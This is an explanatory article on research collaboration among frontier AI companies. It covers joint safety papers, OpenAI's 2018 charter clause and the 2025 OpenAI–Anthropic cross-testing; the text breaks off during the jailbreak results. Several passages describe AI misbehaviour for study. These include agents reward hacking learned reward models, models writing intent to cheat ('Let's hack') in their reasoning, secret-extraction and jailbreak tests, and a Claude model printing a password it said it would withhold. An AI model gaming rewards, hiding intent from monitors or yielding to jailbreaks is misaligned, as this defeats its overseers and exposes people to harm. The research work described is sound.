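# Research collaboration between frontier AI companies: joint papers, shared findings and their limits

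## What counts as research collaboration between AI companies?

Frontier AI companies train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese developers. These companies compete for customers, researchers and chips, but they still learn from each other's research, mostly by reading published results. Direct cooperation is rarer. It consists of a small number of papers co-written by people at competing companies, and a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. How much the companies collaborate therefore depends on whether the term covers learning from published work or only direct cooperation.

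### The companies and their shared origins

The leading American AI companies grew out of a small circle of people. According to the technology news outlet The Information, OpenAI's founders in 2015 included Sam Altman, who had run the startup accelerator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research organisation. Its two main competitors at the time were Google Brain, a research team within Google, and DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014.

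A group of senior staff later left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, with Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former head of research, as chief executive. In 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Meta's research came from its own laboratory, set up in 2013. So a fair number of people who now compete once worked on the same code. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft, which also develops models, has put more than $11 billion into OpenAI.

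Anthropic and OpenAI remain strong rivals despite this. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without their rivalry. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and OpenAI signed a military deal later that month to fill the gap. Desmarais recounts that episode in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (2026) and puts Anthropic's valuation that April at $800 billion, level with OpenAI's.

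### What there is to share

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. In later stages, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers, and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

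Anyone who has the file containing a model's finished weights can run the model, study its internal workings and retrain it, so companies usually guard the weights of their best models, though Meta and others have released some. An API is a paid online connection that lets outsiders send the model questions and receive its answers. A rival can use it to find out how a model behaves, but generally needs the weights to find out why or to change the model. Companies also have training data, software and knowledge of which experiments failed, none of which is contained in the weights or available through the API.

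Much of what the companies share directly concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A safety evaluation is a structured test for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. The evaluator might check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or give it a simulated office job and watch whether it deceives its supervisor. Developers run many such tests themselves and invite outsiders to run others. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes how the company gave four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) a secure environment on its premises for assessing its models and safeguards. This is outside scrutiny rather than collaboration between rivals, because none of the four competes with OpenAI to build frontier models.

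Economists speak of a spillover when a competitor benefits from research it did not pay for. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write that a company entering a market late can free-ride on the front-runner's research and start with better information about customers and regulation. They cite work arguing that such advantages often outweigh those of going first.

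Spillovers from ordinary product research are a loss to the company that paid for it, but a company may want its rivals to copy its safety research. An accident with one company's model can hurt people who aren't its customers and bring regulation down on the whole industry. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to promoting the adoption of safety research across the field. However, the two kinds of research overlap, because a method that makes a model do what its users intend also makes it a better product.

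### How findings pass between rivals

Most publicly visible research collaboration between AI companies happens through five channels. The table lists them by how much rivals must disclose to each other, from least to most.

| Channel | What a company reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Whatever it chooses to print, to everyone at once | Google researchers described the transformer, a network design, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it |
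| Parallel release | Its own results on a problem that rivals are also studying, often with enough detail for comparison | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published methods for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable features |
| Joint position paper | Its researchers' views, and some of their reasons | In 2025 researchers from several rival companies urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning |
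| Reciprocal evaluation | Access to its models, and whatever faults the rival finds | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |
| Joint experiment | Working code, unfinished results, sometimes models | In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips |

The table's order is rough, since a company that publishes a model's weights gives away far more than one whose staff help write a position paper, which argues for a view or a research agenda and reports no new experiment. But the order does reflect how control over disclosure changes. A company that publishes alone decides what to leave out. In a reciprocal evaluation, the rival picks the tests and may find something embarrassing. In a joint experiment, people from both companies see the failures as they happen.

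Publication and parallel release require no agreement between the companies, and on a strict definition neither is collaboration. But leaving them out would give a poor picture of how the field works, since a rival can build on a published method even if nobody planned it.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) instead lists what companies could do together if competition law were less restrictive. The list includes joint safety testing, the exchange of alignment methods, the disclosure of incidents and near-misses, shared computing power for safety work, jointly built models for testing, common technical standards, and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Pauses and standards are agreements about conduct more than research, although either would need research to support it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already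 want to launch a frontier AI standards body around the end of 2026, but according to *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, they disagree about whether the body should test models itself or leave the testing to third parties.

Research also passes between companies through private exchange and staff moves, which leave little public record. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share safety information, but Felstead notes that very few details of the mechanism are public. As an example of a staff move, *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) mentions Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sutskever had earlier moved from Google to OpenAI, and a whole group left together to found Anthropic.

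Confidentiality agreements can stop a departing researcher from taking documents, but they can't do much to stop the researcher from using their sense of which ideas are worth trying. Employers pay heavily for that judgment. Felstead cites a July 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta had hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. Such moves are easy to see, but hardly anyone can trace what knowledge the researcher brought along.

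### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most drastic form of cooperation that any of these companies has put in writing. In it, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that do better than humans at most economically valuable work, and worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

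The wording leaves OpenAI broad discretion. It does not name anyone else to judge whether a rival is value-aligned or safety-conscious, and the clause applies only when the other project gets close "before we do". Suppose OpenAI's leaders gave Anthropic a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and gave themselves 55 percent. Anthropic would meet the typical trigger, but OpenAI's leaders could still argue that nobody had come close before them.

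There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. The company did cite it as evidence of good faith in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which presents it and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI came closest to merging with a rival in November 2023, after its board had dismissed Altman, but the purpose was different. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that the board raised the idea with Amodei as part of an effort to recruit him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly declined the job, and it was unclear whether the merger proposal led to any serious discussion.

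It is somewhat unclear whether the clause still stands in 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement that OpenAI published on 26 April, contains no promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it expects periods in which it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI is predicting cooperation there, whereas in the Charter it committed to stop competing under a stated condition. Desmarais compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

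But the new principles do not mention or repeal the Charter, and OpenAI's website still included it, with the clause intact, in late June 2026. By then OpenAI (2026) had issued a public policy agenda in which it named the five new principles as the guide to its work. Although the clause formally remained, it is hard to find any sign that it still shapes what the company does.

Altman's reported remarks since then support the same conclusion. In October 2026 he told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu, relaying that report, lists them as an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company far enough ahead to stop everyone else. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected the single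 winner. He also said that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for the others to agree, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing. A month later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and described competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power.

### Employees' papers and companies' commitments

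In 2019, a year after the Charter, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI and gave OpenAI email addresses on their paper. They argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety even if every company would prefer to be careful, because each fears losing ground to less careful rivals. One remedy they proposed was collaboration on shared research and engineering challenges. The Charter is a promise by OpenAI, but the paper was the three researchers' own argument and did not bind OpenAI or Anthropic, where Askell later worked.

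A byline does not always show whether a document is a company statement or the view of the individuals who signed it. Altman alone signed *Our principles*, but OpenAI published it as a company statement and then cited it as the basis of its policy work. *People must remain in control of the future* lists Altman, Brockman and OpenAI as authors. The useful test is whether the company has committed to do something. A joint position paper by employees of four rivals usually contains no such commitment. It is evidence that those researchers agree, and perhaps that their employers did not object. A reciprocal evaluation is stronger evidence of what the companies will do, since an employee has no authority to give a competitor's testers access to a model without the company's consent.

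## Which papers have rival companies written together?

Researchers at competing AI companies have published together since at least 2016. Their best-known joint papers are a list of safety problems from that year, two experiments from 2017 and 2018, and several later papers with recommendations for developers. The 2017 experiment has mattered most because its method, training a model on people's choices between two options, became a standard step in building chatbots, including those of companies that had no part in the work.

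### A shared list of problems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that an AI system's designers did not intend. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. Much of the public debate about such accidents then concerned superintelligent machines, and the six thought that this led to needless speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could start to study with the systems they already had, and they named five, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example:

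- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** A robot that earns its reward for an office free of messes might switch off its own vision so that it never finds any.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask people about every object it picks up.
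- **Safe exploration.** It should try out different ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has specified the wrong goal. The oversight problem arises even with the right goal, if checking whether the system meets it takes too much time or effort to do often. Safe exploration concerns what a system does while it is learning, and distributional shift concerns how it behaves in conditions that its training did not cover.

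For each problem, the six reviewed earlier work and proposed experiments. On side effects, for instance, they considered penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings, but a simple penalty would also lead it to prevent natural changes and other people's actions. It would be better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, though standing still can also be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

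*Concrete Problems*, the earliest of these joint papers, was already a position paper. It reported no new experiments and contained no requests to the companies themselves. But by the following June, Amodei and Christiano had both moved to OpenAI and published an experiment with DeepMind on the oversight problem.

### Learning from people's choices

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and a program adjusts the agent to increase that reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a good reward formula for a task such as scrambling an egg, and an agent trained on a poor formula may get a high reward without doing what anyone wanted. Having a person rate everything the agent does is often impractical, because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

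Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found a way to get by with far less human effort. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The sixth author, Tom Brown, gave no employer. Their idea was to train a second neural network, a reward model, to predict which behaviour a person would prefer, and to let the agent practise against its predictions. Three processes run at the same time:

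1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning program adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them.
3. Another program adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit all the choices collected so far.

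As the agent improves it does new things, and people then judge clips of those too.

Nobody in this scheme gives the agent a score. To get from choices to numbers, the researchers assumed that a person's chance of preferring a clip depends on the total reward that the model predicts for it. Write *R*₁ for the sum of the predicted rewards over every moment of clip 1, and *R*₂ for the same sum over clip 2. Then

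$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. The formula comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, and here too only the gap between *R*₁ and *R*₂ matters.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are, which is called the loss. For one pair of clips it is

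$$\text{loss} = -\left[\mu_1 \ln P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) + \mu_2 \ln P(\text{clip 2 preferred})\right]$$

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person chose clip 1, and the values are reversed if they chose clip 2. Both are one half if the person called it a tie. The researchers discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. Since *e*² is 7.39 and *e*¹ is 2.72, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If the person chooses clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If they choose clip 2, which had a predicted chance of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. The program then adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which raises the predicted reward of the chosen clip relative to the other. Over thousands of choices, the model learns to give high rewards to the kind of behaviour that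 people pick.

The researchers assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes press the wrong button. This would lower the 0.73 in the example to 0.71. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the choices, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs where their predictions differed most. This way of choosing pairs was crude, and on some tasks it made the results worse.

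The researchers first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward formula, which they hid from the agent. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared pairs of clips, usually taking three to five seconds per pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the real reward. The researchers also ran versions in which a program replaced the person and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these artificial choices, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the real reward, probably because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success and so gave more guidance along the way.

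The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The researchers collected 5,500 human choices per game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 artificial choices matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but in Space Invaders and Breakout the method never reached that level. Human choices generally worked about as well as the same number of artificial ones, or slightly worse. In Q*bert, agents trained on human choices could not get past the first level, perhaps because such short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human choices did better than those trained in the ordinary way with the same kind of algorithm, because agents rarely overtake a car by chance and the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking one.

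The researchers also trained behaviours that had no reward formula, this time judging the clips themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300.

Across the experiments, people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about 25 dollars in computing and 36 dollars in labour at the US minimum wage, so cutting the number of comparisons further would have saved little.

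In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on without end. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent pursued that part. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent trains.

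"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) thanks OpenAI and DeepMind for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration". The collaboration was easy to support because the games and simulated robots it used were standard test beds for other researchers, and neither company had a chatbot business to protect at the time.

### The Atari follow-up

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed two weaknesses of the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. An agent that starts by moving at random produces few clips worth comparing, and a choice between two clips gives the reward model very little information. The team therefore had the agent first learn to imitate recordings of an expert playing, then improve through comparisons as before. Four of the authors were at DeepMind, and two, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, were at OpenAI.

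They tried this on nine Atari games, three of which they chose because a player has to explore a lot before scoring. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons and the smallest about 1,100. A program that knew the true score again made most of the choices, but contractors made them in some runs.

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The agents reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. The recordings typically halved the human time needed, and without them, comparisons produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, ordinary comparisons also made the agent worse than one that only imitated.

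Human judges did clearly worse than the program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful because they hoped to encourage it. Some agents then got stuck repeating the rewarded movement without reaching anything.

The team also trained new agents from scratch on finished reward models that it no longer updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while the real score fell sharply. This is the reward hacking described in the 2016 list. It did not persist when judges kept comparing new clips during training, which is consistent with what the 2017 team had seen in Pong.

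In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 by approach. The largest category, with 31 papers, was better ways to use human feedback.

### Advice on releasing and testing models

By 2022 several companies were selling access to language models through APIs, and joint papers began to cover how developers should behave. In June, three of these companies, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published a short document, *Best Practices for Deploying Language Models*. The companies asked developers to forbid harmful uses and enforce the ban, reduce unintended harm, document known weaknesses, and work with people outside the company. They issued the text in their own names, but described the practices as preliminary and appointed nobody to check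 that they were followed. The text drew on what the three had learned from selling their own models, so it is hard to tell which practices were new to them.

Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) with researchers from universities and nonprofits. It is about how developers could find out whether a model might cause a disaster, such as one that kills tens of thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

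"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes testing separately whether a model can do extreme harm and whether it is inclined to. It lists nine dangerous abilities, including hacking, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and spreading copies of itself. If a model has enough of these abilities to do extreme harm, the paper recommends that its developer treat it as highly dangerous and assume, for the assessment, that someone will misuse it or that its own goals have gone wrong.

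The paper ended with four requests to frontier developers:

- put resources into research on such tests
- adopt internal policies for running them, reporting the results and acting on them
- give outside researchers access to models
- educate policymakers.

In the body of the paper they went further and wrote that sufficiently worrying results should lead a developer to delay or pause training.

Shevlane and colleagues also considered what rivals should tell each other about test results. Results shared before a release could alert a competitor to a coming product and lead it to rush its own. A company that learned it was behind might also cut back on safety to catch up. They therefore suggested treating alignment problems and dangerous abilities differently. A developer that found an unexpected alignment problem would promptly warn the others, normally with only a general description of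 how it had trained the model. It would report a dangerous ability only once the model had passed a high threshold, and would withhold the details until release. This compromise is workable, but it depends on each company judging honestly whether its own model has passed the threshold.

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its training and release decisions to tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three policies are close to the paper's second request. But governments were pressing for the same thing at the time, and the companies' own staff had helped write the paper, so it may have described existing plans as much as it led to new ones.

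### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The joint paper with the widest backing from rival companies is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). It concerns reasoning models, which write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It argues that developers can read this working, or have another program read it, to catch a model that intends to misbehave. Its authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as smaller companies and independent groups. The two lead authors worked outside these large companies, Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni at the testing organisation Apollo Research. The three senior authors were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one from each.

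They gave two reasons why a model's written reasoning might be informative. First, on hard enough tasks, a transformer model has to write something down, because it can carry out only so many steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. The text then acts as its working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks, even when they may not need to. In earlier experiments, models that were about to cheat often wrote that they intended to, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

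"Chain of Thought Monitorability" cautions against relying too heavily on monitoring a model's written reasoning. A chain of thought can leave things out, some harmful acts need little reasoning, and a model may be unsafe even if a monitor finds nothing suspicious. The paper also calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile, because companies might lose it through changes in training or by moving to designs in which models reason without words.

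They asked frontier developers to build good tests of how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning, and to publish the results in system cards, the documents that companies release with a new model. They also asked developers to consider those results when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if the newer version's reasoning had become harder to read. But they thought a developer could reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning if the training method that caused it greatly improved the model's alignment. They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to customers, since doing so could push a company to train its models to write reasoning that looks presentable.

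According to a footnote, the paper gave its authors' views and not necessarily those of their employers. Five months later, Google DeepMind claimed it as a company achievement when Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, cited it as joint work by the company's teams and named OpenAI and Anthropic among the partners. But the new agreement they announced was with the UK institute alone. It covered access to Google DeepMind's models and data, joint reports, and more research on monitoring models' reasoning. Because the institute does not sell models, it is a much easier partner for this kind of access than OpenAI would be.

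Researchers at Google DeepMind also made some progress on the first request. In October 2025 they proposed two measurements in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can score both from a written prompt, so a developer can track them with little effort. However, the measurements are indirect, and a good score would not establish that a monitor will catch real misbehaviour.

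Since then, models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which weakens the argument from necessity. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) acknowledges that these advances already cast doubt on the future of the approach. It nevertheless reports that training models specifically to keep their reasoning informative helped, whether or not their reasoning had already become less informative. The researchers do not yet know how well the improvement survives further training. If it does, the third request of the 2025 paper becomes more practical, because a developer could repair a model's reasoning instead of choosing between an unreadable model and an older one.

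### The Singapore Consensus and the papers of 2026

The companies also take part in a much larger joint project organised by the government of Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. The writers began with existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and revised their text over several rounds of comments. They sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

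A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which appeared in July. Its contributors included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The Chinese companies' participation is its main difference from the chain-of-thought paper, which listed no author from a Chinese company. People from outside the companies led the writing of both papers. For the Singapore Consensus, they came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China.

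The new edition added a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand misuse and failures, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Its most urgent topics include AI-assisted cyberattacks, the safety of models whose weights anyone can download, and how to test and control models that can tell when someone is testing them. It puts the downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The writers of that report collected information from leading developers about what those companies already do.

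The Singapore texts mostly address people who fund and plan research, but they also call for sharing information, even between competitors, where necessary. The 2026 edition says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, part of the problem is that companies don't always use what they already know, and an agreed list of research topics can't do much about that. All the contributors took part as individuals, and it is hard to point to anything a company did because of either edition.

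*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a smaller position paper, appeared in May 2026. It argued that alignment research had so far concentrated on preventing failures, and proposed that safe systems should also actively help people to live well, in ways that users shape. Ruben Laukkonen was at Oxford, and his co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The subject is more philosophical than monitoring or dangerous abilities, and rivals have little commercial reason to avoid discussing it together.

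Two months later, employees of the main rivals signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It was not a research paper, but it had more senior names than any of the papers. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Dragan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both co-written the chain-of-thought paper. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not promise that their own companies would slow down.

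Cooperation between the companies themselves followed in the autumn, though not on papers. By then, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address safety issues, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The three companies are planning a standards body that would operate without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

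### Have position papers replaced joint experiments?

Nobody seems to have counted the joint papers by rival companies, so it is unclear whether rivals have gone from running experiments together to only writing recommendations, as this history might suggest. The available counts measure other things. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that 60 percent of AI papers with a company among their authors also had a university or other educational institution. This suggests that companies usually partnered with academics, but it doesn't show how often they partnered with competitors. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) covers 180 OpenAI publications and reports authorship for 30 of them, of which 13 had outside co-authors, but it does not separate rivals from universities. Delaney and colleagues assigned each safety paper to one company, based on the company's website or the first author's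 employer, so any joint paper in their set is counted under only one company.

Askell and colleagues came closest to an overall judgment in 2019, when they wrote that active research collaboration in AI, especially across institutions and borders, was "fairly limited in quantity, scale, and scope".

The employers listed on the six best-known papers with named authors give a rough picture. Google Brain, DeepMind and Google DeepMind share one column, and a dash marks the years before Anthropic existed.

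| Paper | All authors | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | New experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 6 | 3 | 1 | – | No |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | 3 | 2 | – | Yes |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | 6 | 4 | 2 | – | Yes |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | 41 | 11 | 6 | 5 | No |
| Laukkonen and colleagues, 2026 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 1 | No |

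The shift looks real on this evidence, but the sample is small and weighted toward famous papers. It also begins with a position paper, so the companies did not simply move from joint experiments to joint opinions. Joint experiments are also easy to miss, because a technical paper by a few specialists attracts less attention than a position paper with 41 authors.

Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), an experimental study of how well published safeguards for language models withstand attacks. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed that year to a joint report on circuit tracing, a way of following the steps of a model's internal computation. OpenAI and Anthropic also obtained new results by testing each other's models, but they did not write them up as a co-authored paper.

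The most prominent joint papers since 2022 have mostly been position papers, with far more authors than the early ones. Rivals still run experiments together when the material is already public, as the Atari games were in 2017 and the safeguards were in 2025. None of these papers describes rival companies jointly training a new frontier model, which would require them to share the data and methods they compete on.

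## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other was already selling. Both found faults in every model they tried. Anthropic concluded that none of them was egregiously misaligned and that OpenAI's o3 behaved better overall than its own Claude Opus 4. The exercise also exposed weaknesses in the tests. In 2026 the companies discussed a binding agreement on further testing but reportedly abandoned it.

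### How the companies set up the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, and published separate reports on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, its own models that ran ChatGPT at the time. Anthropic tested those four models and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

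Of the OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly. The Claude models can do either, and OpenAI usually left their reasoning switched on. Anthropic skipped OpenAI's o3-pro because it did not run on the API that best suited Anthropic's testing tools, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. GPT-5 had not come out yet.

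Each company's testers sent prompts to the other's models through an API, as a paying customer would, and had no access to the weights. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model. A filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, for example, would have kept the testers from learning how the model responds to them.

Each company used tests it already had and changed them as little as possible. This made the exercise quick to organise and exposed each model to situations that its own developer might not have thought of, but it meant the companies never agreed on a common test. Both wanted to see what a model tends to do in deliberately difficult situations, so a 10 percent failure rate does not mean that one customer in ten would see the same behaviour.

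### What OpenAI found in Claude

A business that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model standing instructions, called a system message, that customers don't see. The model should put these ahead of a customer's requests, and put its developer's safety rules ahead of both. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. One of its tests hides a secret in the system message and then tries to get the model to reveal it. When the secret was a password, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score of 1.000. In a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini, but still failed occasionally. In one conversation, Opus 4 recognised the trick and decided not to reveal the password, but printed it anyway while explaining what it was doing.

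In a second test, a simulated user spent several turns pushing the model to break its standing instructions. The two Claude models did best, with o3 slightly behind. The scoring was rather literal, though. One system message told the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend having a severe allergic reaction. Every model gave plain medical advice instead of a poem. The test counted this as a failure, although OpenAI agreed it was the right thing to do.

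#### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions from a benchmark called StrongREJECT and put each one to the models in roughly 20 disguised versions. An automatic grader then gave every answer a "badness" score between 0 and 1. OpenAI's main measure looks only at the most successful tenth of the attempts:

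$$\text{score} = \text{average of } (1 - \text{badness}) \text{ over the worst 10 percent of answers}$$

With 20 versions of a question, the worst 10 percent is two answers. Suppose a model refuses 18 times and the grader scores the other two answers 0.8 and 0.6 for harm. The model's score for that question is the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3. This strictness is reasonable because an attacker can keep trying until one version works. But if a model resists all 20 versions and the grader mistakes one harmless reply for a fully harmful one, that single error lowers the score from 1 to 0.5.

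Grading errors distorted the comparison. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord wanted help keeping certain groups of people out of some apartments. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's response, which listed lawful criteria and said to apply them equally to every applicant.

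Some of the differences were real. The Claude models complied more often than o3 with harmful requests phrased as questions about history. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker than all four reasoning models. In some cases, Claude resisted requests in less widely spoken languages apparently because it did not understand them, so understanding those languages better might make it less safe.

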